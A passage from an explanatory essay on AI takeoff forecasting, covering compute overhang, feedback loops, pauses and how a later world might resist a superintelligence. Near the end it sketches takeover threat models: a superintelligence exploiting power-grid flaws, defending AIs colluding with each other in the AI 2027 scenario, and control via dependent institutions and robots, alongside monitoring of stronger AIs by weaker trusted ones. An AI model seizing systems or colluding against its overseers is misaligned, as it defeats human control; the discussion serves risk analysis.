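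Part of this correlation is an assumption. Some of the model's parameters make takeoff both earlier and faster, because they increase AI's effect on research before and after the superhuman coder. But the modellers also specified that fast improvement in coding should tend to go with fast improvement in taste. That seems reasonable, since both skills presumably come from similar training, but it means the 35 per cent isn't independent evidence that early arrivals are fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, isn't sure the correlation is right.

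Lifland's adjustments weaken the relationship a little further. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy, and he thinks these would matter most when better taste alone fails to produce an explosion. He therefore raises the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year from 26 to 30 per cent, but within three years from 43 to 60 per cent.

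The model's arrival date depends heavily on a few guesses. Thomas Kwa, who built a simplified version in February 2026, points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that a single parameter in the original could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Kwa's version doesn't use time horizons and assumes that AI never automates quite all of the research. It still predicts that AI will automate 99 per cent by about 2032, and in most runs AI software becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035. Kwa doesn't use it to predict takeoff, but it suggests that AI could become extremely powerful within a decade even without the explosive dynamics of the fastest scenarios.

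### Software, chips and factories

AI can speed up its own improvement in three ways, and Forethought expects them to start in the order shown here. The probabilities are rough guesses that don't account for regulation or conflict.

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and the ways people use a trained model | About three months to train a new leading model | about 50% |
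| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better chipmaking equipment | Many months to adapt factories and print a stock of new chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | Uses robots to build and run more chip factories | Years to build a factory | about 80% |

AI will probably automate software development first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can record their own staff doing it to get training data. Much of the knowledge in chip technology passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't develop AI, and testing a design often means making something physical. Automating chip production requires robots that can mine, transport, build and maintain, and robotics has progressed slowly.

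A loop keeps accelerating if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so it is quite uncertain whether this loop would keep accelerating. For chip technology, a doubling of all research inputs has historically come with about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though researchers' thinking accounts for only part of that. In chip production, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots' design makes acceleration more likely. The slower a loop is, the more confident Forethought is that it would eventually accelerate.

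The software loop is the one most likely to produce an early superintelligence, so a late arrival suggests that this loop is weak. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software loop has a 50 per cent chance of being strong enough to accelerate, and that superintelligence would arrive before 2050 in 80 per cent of worlds where it is and 20 per cent of worlds where it isn't. If 2050 passes without superintelligence, the chance that the loop is strong falls to 20 per cent. An explosion after that date would probably have to wait for better chips or new factories.

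A late arrival is weaker evidence of a slow rise in power if AI never got far enough to do the research by itself, because the software loop would not have started. A single missing idea could delay human-level AI until 2080, and once somebody found it, the software loop could run as fast as it would have with an earlier arrival.

An explosion that depends on factories can start slowly and still become very fast. In Forethought's gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology accelerates progress, which at first is no faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. Progress speeds up as robots build more factories, until effective compute doubles in months or less. Suppose the first doubling took four years and each later one took 80 per cent as long as the one before. The first five doublings would take over thirteen years, and an observer in the first decade might reasonably conclude that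 no explosion was happening. The next five would take about four and a half years.

Such an explosion could also go much further than one that used software alone, because new chips and factories roughly double the orders of magnitude available. But an early software explosion wouldn't rule out the other loops. In Forethought's bumpy scenario, software quickly improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and further progress comes from chips and factories. In its rapid scenario, software gains at least six orders of magnitude, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking so much that progress never visibly pauses. A late superintelligence that relied on factories would therefore become more capable than an early one only if the early one somehow never built any.

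### Growth in computing power after 2030

Takeoff will also be slower if its inputs grow more slowly, and computing power can't keep growing as fast as it has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on electricity and other resources. At the 4.5-fold annual growth it reports, they would reach those limits in about six years, around 2031.

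Politics could slow the rise sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites The Economist's count of at least 20 American data centre projects stopped by local opposition in the first three months of 2026. The paper also raises the possibility that AI companies will "run out of GDP", because the rest of the economy won't grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments.

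What would such a slowdown do to capability? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that METR's time horizon and the computing power used for AI research both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use computing power. It follows that

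growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of computing power

If growth in computing power halves, growth in the time horizon halves too, because slower growth in chips also slows the software.

They applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80 per cent success rate at the same tasks is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period. A superintelligence that arrived in 2080 would go through its whole takeoff in such a period unless something restored the growth.

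Whitfill and colleagues checked one of the model's predictions on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family used the same algorithms and differed only in training compute. As predicted, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. This supports their view of how compute affects the time horizon when algorithms stay the same, but it doesn't test their assumption that research labour, human or artificial, can't speed up algorithmic progress by itself. As they acknowledge, that assumption rules out a software explosion from the start, so their forecast can't count as evidence against one.

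In METR's simplified model, computing power doubles in 2030, and its growth then declines steadily to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Kwa chose these figures to approximate the inputs of the AI Futures Model. They are assumptions, but they allow a rough comparison of two takeoffs.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute rises by slightly more than one order of magnitude a year. At one order of magnitude a year, developers would cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude in four years, but at 0.3 they would need about thirteen. The lower rate would result if computing power grew 1.5-fold a year, as it does in METR's assumed series in the late 2040s, and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, to about 1.35-fold a year.

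Both figures leave out AI's own contribution to the research. In Davidson's simulations, that contribution cut the time AI took to go from performing 20 per cent of tasks to performing all of them by a factor of about 2.5. If it had the same effect in both cases, the takeoffs would last about a year and a half and a little over five years. The difference would shrink further if AI could also restore the growth of its inputs, for instance by designing better chips or earning enough to buy more of them.

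Progress could also stop for a while before it reaches human level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists a stall by 2030 as one of four kinds of scenario that the OECD considers plausible. Possible causes include diminishing returns from larger training runs, a shortage of computing power, a fall in investment and a lack of new algorithms. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic later in the year, so a stall had probably not begun by then, but one could still come.

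The common-cause argument would be weaker after a stall of this kind. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that once scaling reaches its limits, further progress may require a sharp break with today's method of training one large model and then refining it. The difficulty of improving the old method would be little evidence of how hard the new one is to improve. A successor to today's language models might be just as hard to improve, or it might go from human level to superintelligence in months.

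### How long each round takes

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, which allows capability to reach infinity on a definite date. Nobody expects this literally, but some modellers think the approach to infinity describes part of an explosion well. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines what happens when improvement comes in separate rounds, each of which takes time. He argues that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than the continuous models suggest.

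His argument depends on the "generation time", the time AI needs to complete one round of a feedback loop. If every round takes at least a month, only finitely many fit into a decade, so capability at the end of the decade is finite, however much each round adds. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds shorten towards zero quickly enough that their total length stays finite. Chalmers's processor doublings do this, since each takes half as long as the last. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shorten too slowly, and their total length grows without limit.

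Ord thinks real generation times will stop falling well before they reach zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but the gains will soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months to try out. A replacement for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades to develop.

These differences compound. A three-month loop that doubles capability each round produces forty doublings in ten years, while a three-year loop with the same gain per round produces three. To keep up, the three-year loop would have to multiply capability by 4,096 each round. If a late takeoff depends mainly on factories, Ord's analysis gives a good reason to expect it to be slow.

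It gives no reason to expect generation times themselves to be longer in 2080. They could be much shorter if robots can already build factories in weeks by then. Forethought expects AI to shorten many of the delays in chipmaking, and ordinary engineering may shorten some of them first. The link between arrival date and generation time depends on which loop a late superintelligence has to use, which depends on why it is late.

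Ord expects progress in an explosion to start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then speed up as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, he expects progress to settle into a faster exponential and finally level off. He warns against assuming that every explosion levels off at the same height. One could stop early because of gaps in its training data, a poor basic algorithm or some weakness in the AI that started it. A slow, late takeoff might then end in a permanently weaker system, even though physics would allow a stronger one. Ord doesn't suggest that late explosions are more prone to this than early ones.

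Slow growth in his sense could still be very fast by ordinary standards. He points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, it would deliver a decade of human progress every year.

### How strong the feedback is now

If AI's work on AI already sustained its own acceleration, there would be less reason to think that an early takeoff could fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this in September 2026. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when human staff, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. In their simplest calculation, that requires

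return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The response of capability to algorithms is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The remaining term is the percentage by which research effort rises with each extra point on the index. If it is about 15 per cent, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to 1 per cent more research effort, and the loop just sustains itself.

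Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. From this fourfold gain over 16 points, they estimate a gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The total gain would have had to be about ninefold to reach the threshold.

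The true figure over that period is probably lower than 9 per cent, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, and engineers' work is only one input to research. But they also think the response is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. The effect at the end of the period could be much stronger than the average since early 2025.

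The estimate is consistent with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has accelerated. Companies are still adding staff and chips, and AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to sustain the acceleration on its own.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long explosion either. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training involves two procedures that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that procedure's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would surge and then stall until AI learned to improve the other procedure. Ord similarly notes that whether an explosion continues depends on the whole path ahead, so a favourable or unfavourable measurement today is only limited evidence of whether it will continue.

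The same formula makes the common-cause argument more exact. If research effort still triples each year but the return to research is 0.5 instead of 1, because ideas are harder to find, algorithms become only about 1.7 times as efficient each year, and human-level AI arrives later. The threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration also doubles, to about 31 per cent a point, so an explosion is less likely when human-level AI does arrive.

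One can infer a low return from a late arrival only by knowing how research effort changed in the meantime. If the return stayed at 1 but research effort grew only 1.7-fold a year, perhaps because investors had lost interest, algorithms would also improve 1.7-fold a year. Human-level AI would arrive just as late, but the threshold for an explosion would still be 15 per cent.

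## Why a later arrival may mean a faster rise in power

The main reason to expect a late takeoff to be faster than an early one is compute overhang, which is computing power that already exists when a new AI method arrives and that developers can use at once. If industry keeps making chips and building data centres for decades before anyone finds a method for human-level AI, a great deal of computing power will be available when someone does.

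Suppose researchers discover the method in 2080. Developers can use it in data centres built for other purposes, so the first full-sized system may be far larger than anything they could have trained in 2030. They can then run copies of the system on the same chips. If the copies are good at AI research, they can start improving the method immediately, with plenty of chips for their experiments. In 2030, developers might have had to build new data centres before doing this on the same scale.

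Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so developers can run many copies of a new model even if training it took every chip they had. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a post that models takeoff, includes a rule of thumb for how the number of copies grows. A training run with a hundred times as much computation produces a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data. To finish in the same time, developers need a supercomputer a hundred times as large. Each copy of the new model takes ten times as much computation to run, so the new machine can run ten times as many copies as the old machine could run of the smaller model.

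### Spare chips and wasteful software

*Why we need friendly AI* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how an overhang of spare hardware could arise if computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult" to find. Once researchers find them, AIs could spread across the existing hardware until they outnumber people, and they might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds.

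Later writers also use "overhang" for the remaining room to improve software on existing hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines an intelligence explosion that would come from such improvements alone.

A later arrival can mean a larger overhang of spare hardware, because more chips will have been produced. But each year of successful research shrinks the other kind of overhang, the room for better software.

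Both kinds grow together if hardware improves faster than software. Suppose human-level AI needs a fixed amount of effective compute. With a thousand times more chips, developers can reach that amount using software a thousand times less efficient. Copies of their first human-level system could then look for the thousandfold efficiency improvement that nobody had needed to find.

### The case for a late, fast takeoff

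Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a popular argument that cheap hardware would probably bring human-level AI before 2060. The argument assumes that software will soon follow the hardware. In a summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suggested that AI depends on rare insights, which hiring can't speed up much, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten.

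They linked the arrival date to the speed of takeoff. If hardware is the constraint, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford to, on one of the largest computers in existence. That will leave little computing power for extra copies, so at first the intelligence explosion can go no faster than hardware grows. If software is the constraint, hardware will pass the necessary level long before AI arrives, so the explosion can be sudden. An optimist about software should therefore expect an early, gradual takeoff, and a pessimist should expect a late, sharp one. Sandberg added that it looked hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff.

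But according to the common-cause argument, a hard problem both delays AI and slows its later progress, so takeoff would be late and smooth. This is coherent if human-level AI needs so much computation that hardware is still the constraint decades from now. The two sides disagree about whether hardware or something else will limit researchers in 2080.

In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in favor of shorter timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI uses this term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is a higher bar than human-level AI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. In it, Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. He thought shorter timelines would make coordination easier and would probably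 slow takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander guessed at the reasoning behind this. Intensive research now would find most of the easy software improvements, so further progress would require giant computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. If people do little research now, a moderately superhuman AI might discover the neglected improvements itself and become far more intelligent before anyone noticed. Alexander was sceptical that hurrying now would give people more time later. His version also depends more on the amount of research before takeoff than on the date. If AI arrives in 2080 after fifty years of intensive research, people will have found the easy improvements long before.

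Daniel Kokotajlo combined both kinds of overhang in his December 2025 comments on the results of the AI Futures Project's model. The model associates early arrivals with fast takeoffs, but he wrote that part of him expects takeoff on longer timelines to be "extremely fast". He reasoned that vast amounts of computing power will have piled up by then, and that the first methods to cross the important thresholds will use it inefficiently. He offered this as an intuition and put no number on it. In the model's slow takeoffs, some intelligence explosions fizzle out and superintelligence has to wait for more computing power, but enough spare chips would remove that wait.

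### How many copies could run

A simple formula shows how much an overhang might matter:

number of copies = total computing power ÷ computing power needed to run one copy

Suppose a human-level system arrived in 2030 and the world's chips could run a million copies of it. If the stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 9,500 times larger by 2040, and the same system arriving then could run as 9.5 billion copies, roughly one for every person on Earth. At 1.3-fold a year, the stock would be only about 14 times larger, enough for 14 million copies. Both rates are illustrative, and growth in computing power will probably slow after 2030. But even at 1.3-fold a year, the stock would grow about 500,000-fold in fifty years, so a very distant arrival date can make up for slow growth.

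The gain from a later arrival can disappear if the system needs more computing power per copy. If a system built in 2040 needs 9,500 times as much per copy as one that would have worked in 2030, developers can run only a million copies, even with the faster growth. If it needs 100,000 times as much, they can run only about 95,000. At the slower growth rate, needing 14 times as much is enough to cancel ten years of accumulated computing power. A late arrival may even be a sign that the system needs a lot of computing power, because developers might have built one that needed less sooner.

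Extra copies also bring diminishing returns in research. The takeoff model described above assumes that a hundred times as many copies of the same AI researcher do ten times as much research. Under that assumption, 9,500 times as many copies would speed up research about 98-fold, and 14 times as many would speed it up less than fourfold.

### New methods on old computers

Nobody can test future AI methods on today's chips, but people have tested modern software on older hardware, and the best-known experiments use chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated that Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. At its largest, the overhang was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress,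 or two to three orders of magnitude in computing power.

Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time using measurements of how many positions per second Stockfish could search on old processors. These measurements moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Desktop chess programs of the period didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so the largest gap was still about ten years.

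He also tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version, but good desktop processors had become only 8 times faster. The faster processor accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of the difference in playing strength, depending on which ratings he used. He only had time to test fast games. A much older program, Rebel 6, lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so he couldn't measure the difference between them.

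Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested software and hardware from two decades apart on a different task. A SAT solver tries to make a long logical formula true by choosing which of its variables are true and which are false. Each solver had up to 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many the best program in each group solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
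|---|---|---|
| Best old solver (1996–2003) | 73 | 93 |
| Best new solver (2016–2019) | 106 | 195 |

Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had contributed at least as much as hardware. Their results are also relevant to the overhang argument because the new methods produce a bigger jump on better hardware. Switching from the best old solver to the best new one adds 33 solved problems on the 1999 computer and 102 on the 2019 computer.

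Part of that difference may come from how people write software. Programmers tune their programs to the computers of their own time, so a program may waste some of the power of an older or newer machine. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical engine that beats its predecessor using 1 per cent of the old hardware, while the predecessor would need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. The overhang for such a method depends on whether the test runs the new program on old hardware or the old program on new hardware.

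Language models follow a similar pattern. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the scale of training in 2017, they estimated a factor of about 77. That scale is well beyond what they trained, since their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns.

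### How far chess carries over

Chess is a narrow task with fixed rules, and Stockfish 8 runs on almost any processor. Neural networks depend more on the hardware. Hippke found that the neural chess program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to play equally well on a 1990s processor, and some networks may not fit on old machines at all. He warned that if human-level AI depends on a new kind of chip, existing chips will be of little use until factories have made enough of the new ones. A million idle chips might also lack the memory, or the fast connections between them, that a large AI system needs.

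The chess results also show diminishing returns. When Hippke halved the computation at the slow end of his tests, Stockfish lost up to 335 rating points, enough for the faster version to score about 87 per cent against the slower one. At the fast end, halving it lowered the rating by only 14 points, enough for a score of about 52 per cent. If general intelligence has similarly diminishing returns to computation, a large overhang would let developers run many copies without making any one copy much more capable.

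Chess programs also improved gradually, as programmers refined them year by year and ran each new version on the latest computers. The experiments are good evidence that existing hardware can do much more than current software gets from it. But the figure of two to three orders of magnitude could easily be wrong for AI, and the experiments don't show that the gains would come suddenly.

### Objections to the overhang argument

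An overhang can form only if something stops people from using the chips earlier. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one participant objected that a sudden takeoff requires a sudden jump in the ability to use available resources, and the overhang can't explain that jump. If AI improves gradually, systems just below human level should already be using most of the chips that human-level systems could use.

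A single missing idea could cause the jump. The transformer is a partial precedent, because it let developers get much more from the same hardware, but its advantage grew with scale, and people needed years of larger training runs to realise most of it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in computing power may itself drive much of what looks like progress in algorithms. In their reconstruction, 88 per cent of the progress up to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude, came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which are worth more on larger computers. If growth in computing power drives progress in software in this way, software will seldom fall decades behind hardware.

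A second problem is that AI companies today seem to use most of the chips they can buy. This looks like Sandberg's hardware-limited case, in which there is little overhang. But if a new method makes an AI far more valuable, companies can move chips to it from weaker models. The largest training run also uses only part of the world's chip supply. A commenter on the takeoff model argued that overhang depends on this share, and that the remaining pool doubles every couple of years as spending on AI chips grows.

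This reply is also a problem for Altman's position. A LessWrong user pointed out that if AI arrives very soon, developers won't have finished scaling up, so an early takeoff could also have a large overhang. Kokotajlo's intuition holds only if the stock of usable chips grows faster than the share that developers already use.

The expectation of an early arrival may also drive the build-up of chips. Investors pay for data centres because they expect AI to be valuable soon. If progress disappoints them, they will buy fewer chips, and the old ones will wear out. Suppose the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year in a boom that leads to human-level AI in four years. Suppose instead that investors lose interest, the stock grows 1.3-fold a year, and human-level AI takes fourteen years. In both cases the stock has grown about 39-fold by the time AI arrives, so the ten-year delay creates no extra overhang.

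If the slow growth continues for another ten years, the late system does start with a larger stock of chips. Other industries may also keep demand for chips high, and AI below human level can still earn enough to pay for more of them. The objection is therefore strongest against delays of a decade or so that follow a collapse in investment. LessWrong users noticed the same connection in Altman's conduct, and one asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would raise money to manufacture more AI chips.

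### Pausing AI development

If governments stop training but allow chip production to continue, they may create an overhang. Suppose they ban large training runs for five years while computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. When the ban ends, developers have nearly a hundred times as much computing power as when it began, and they can use it immediately. AI arrives later than it would have otherwise, but progress after the ban could be much faster.

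*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* reaches the same conclusion for a pause in software research. In its model, takeoff begins when investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency add up to 36 orders of magnitude. If software research stops, investment and hardware efficiency must supply more of that total, which leaves more software improvements for AI to find during takeoff. The post also assumes that AI finds software improvements faster than it can build hardware, so the pause makes takeoff faster.

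In the post's model, tripling the rate at which developers use up their room to invest more before takeoff raises the peak speed of takeoff from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. The post argues that a pause in software research would have a similar effect, but these figures don't come from simulating one. The post calls them illustrative and says that the model, after 33 hours of work, may be wrong in important ways. In scenarios where investment has already reached its maximum before takeoff, raising it earlier doesn't change the speed.

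The effect of a delay depends on which activities stop. A LessWrong user distinguished ten years of continuous research from a ten-year halt followed by rapid construction. Human-level AI could arrive on the same date in both cases, but after the halt developers would start with worse software that had more room for improvement. A ban on large training runs alone would fall between these cases. Researchers could still experiment on small computers, but they might miss methods like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

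Governments could also limit chips. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports that Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause. It lists chips that report their location, physical inspections and matched reductions in computing power among the ways to verify an agreement. Matched reductions would shrink the overhang directly. Even without these measures, a training ban would remove one reason to buy chips, so production would probably grow more slowly than in the five-year example.

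Another proposal, Plan A, pauses AI in the mid-2030s at a level that beats top human experts. Under the plan, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it on the Effective Altruism Forum, countries would limit growth to one doubling a year by trading a capped supply of computing power. If computing power itself doubled every year, it would still grow 32-fold in five years. But the AIs would be using that computing power throughout the pause, so fewer chips would be idle at the end. Whether a software overhang built up would depend on how much AI research people let the AIs do.

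In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) found that for many settings of his models the best course was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. A brief pause leaves little time for chips to accumulate. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases by about 60 per cent in six months, compared with 98-fold in five years. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

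### Why the reason for the delay matters

A setback to civilisation could produce the reverse of an overhang. If a war destroyed the chip factories but the research papers survived, people might know how to build human-level AI before they had enough chips to do it. They would build it as soon as they could afford the hardware, and further progress would have to wait for new factories. A disaster that destroyed the knowledge and left the chips intact could produce an overhang, but only if people kept the chips working while they rediscovered the software.

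The table compares how each kind of delay would affect takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, if nothing else changed.

| Reason for the late date | Situation when human-level AI arrives | Likely effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is harder | Each system may need most of the available chips, and the next steps may be hard too | Slower |
| Money, chips or research staff grow more slowly | Developers have little spare computing power, and it continues to grow slowly | Slower |
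| One idea is missing | Chips have accumulated, and the new method can use them if it suits them | Faster, possibly much faster |
| Governments pause training but not chip production | Developers have many more chips, and their software has improved little | Faster once the pause ends |
| Governments pause both training and chip production | Developers have about as many chips as before the pause, or fewer | About the same, or slower |
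| Civilisation suffers a setback | Chips and factories are scarce, but much of the knowledge may survive | Slower at first, then faster if industry recovers |

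## The world that a later superintelligence would enter

The speed of takeoff affects how capable a superintelligence becomes, but its power also depends on the resources within its reach and on who can resist it. Both will change before it arrives. A system that could get past every defence in 2030 might achieve much less against a world that had spent fifty years preparing, or much more if it could by then send instructions to a billion robots.

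An invented example shows how preparation can reduce a system's power without changing its capability. Suppose a superintelligence looks for flaws in the software that runs a power grid, and each flaw independently has a 10 per cent chance of letting it take control. With n flaws, its chance of success is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If the grid has 1,000 flaws in 2030, a superintelligence that attacks it then is practically certain to succeed. If weaker AI systems have helped engineers fix 99 per cent of the flaws by 2080, ten are left, and the same superintelligence has a 65 per cent chance. Fixing 99.9 per cent would leave one flaw and a 10 per cent chance. Because the attacker needs only one flaw, defenders gain little until they have fixed nearly all of them.

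### Defences, institutions and rivals

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare three worlds, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Superintelligence would come after this milestone, perhaps soon after. In the 2027 world, governments and most industries outside software still use little AI, and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful AI. By 2035, systems at least as good as those of early 2026 have had about a decade to spread, so people are used to them and better equipped to adopt stronger ones. By 2045, AI is probably part of most of the economy.

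The spread of weaker AI helps defenders because they can use it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give the example of Google, which added language models to its tools for finding security problems in open-source software. They also expect AI to improve screening for dangerous biological sequences. But attackers get weaker AI too. Taylor and MacAskill point out that more people might become able to make biological weapons even as defences against them improve, and they only weakly expect the benefits of wider use to outweigh the drawbacks.

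Institutions also learn from failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new limits on trading, including circuit breakers. A superintelligence arriving in 2080 would face institutions that had been through many more such shocks. That experience would help most with problems like the earlier ones, but a superintelligence might cause a new kind.

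More safety research could make it easier for people to keep control of a superintelligence, however capable it is. Much of the early work came out of the effective altruism movement, which has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If its resources kept growing at those rates from 2027 to 2045, they would be 6 to 55 times as large, though Forethought acknowledges that the movement could also die out.

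One main idea in this research is to use weaker, trusted AIs to monitor stronger ones and to harden critical systems against them. This works best if the stronger AI is only a little ahead, so it depends on a gradual takeoff. Today's models learn from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to train to respect human values. If superintelligence is delayed until 2045, developers may by then have moved to a method without that advantage.

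The AIs used for defence might not side with the people relying on them. The AI Futures Project argues that if the attacker's AI and the defender's AI both have goals their makers didn't intend, there is no defence. In its *AI 2027* scenario, the United States and China rely on AIs to protect them from each other, and the AIs make a deal between themselves. In that case, a million weaker AIs would not help to oppose a superintelligence, and might even add to its resources.

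A later superintelligence may also have more rivals close behind it. Kapoor and Narayanan say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that adversaries, especially states, can match the leading AI systems within months. How much protection this gives depends on how fast the leader is improving. If capability could be measured on a single scale, a six-month lead would make the leader 19 per cent more capable than its rivals if capability doubled every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. Close rivals therefore reduce the leader's relative power if late takeoffs are slow, but they may hardly matter if a compute overhang makes a late takeoff sudden.

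Fifty extra years are of little use if nobody funds this preparation. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that governments have been reluctant to invest in withstanding AI-related harm, partly because the American federal government has become so slow at making ordinary policy. A long period without a disaster might also persuade people that they can stop preparing.

### Robots and dependence

A superintelligence in 2030 would need people for almost all physical work, including running power stations, replacing its broken chips and carrying out its experiments. People could refuse to do it. By 2080, robots might do most of this work, and the system could then build what it had designed without persuading anyone to help.

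More robots in the world would not necessarily give a later superintelligence more power over its opponents. Suppose it controls 1 per cent of them. That is 100,000 robots if the world has 10 million, and 10 million if the world has a billion. It can build a hundred times as much in the second case, but other people and systems control the other 99 per cent, so their ability to stop it has also grown a hundredfold.

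Its share could rise quickly if the robots all ran on similar software. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many products rely on one AI model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit all of them. They compare this danger to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also imagine a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and could destroy data on a catastrophic scale if it misbehaved. So a world with hundreds of competing robot makers might be much safer than one with two, even if the number of robots were the same.

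The longer institutions rely on AI, the more a superintelligence could also control just by taking over existing software. A bank that has left its payments to AI for thirty years may no longer employ anyone who could process them by hand. A government might be unable to switch off a suspect system without also stopping pensions and tax collection. Armed forces could become just as dependent, and some have started to buy AI from civilian companies. The AI Futures Project notes that the American Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025.

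People could limit this by keeping AI out of the most important decisions. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* agree that current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making. The *AI 2027* group adds that handing over important decisions might make sense once people have rigorous evidence that the AIs are safe. After fifty years of reliable service, many people would probably think they had that evidence.

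Preparing for a superintelligence can also make people more dependent on AI. The best defence for a power grid may be an AI that monitors it constantly and repairs it in seconds, but a superintelligence that took over this AI would control the grid. A long delay could weaken or strengthen the eventual superintelligence, depending a good deal on whether people can still run such systems without AI.

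### Slow adoption as protection

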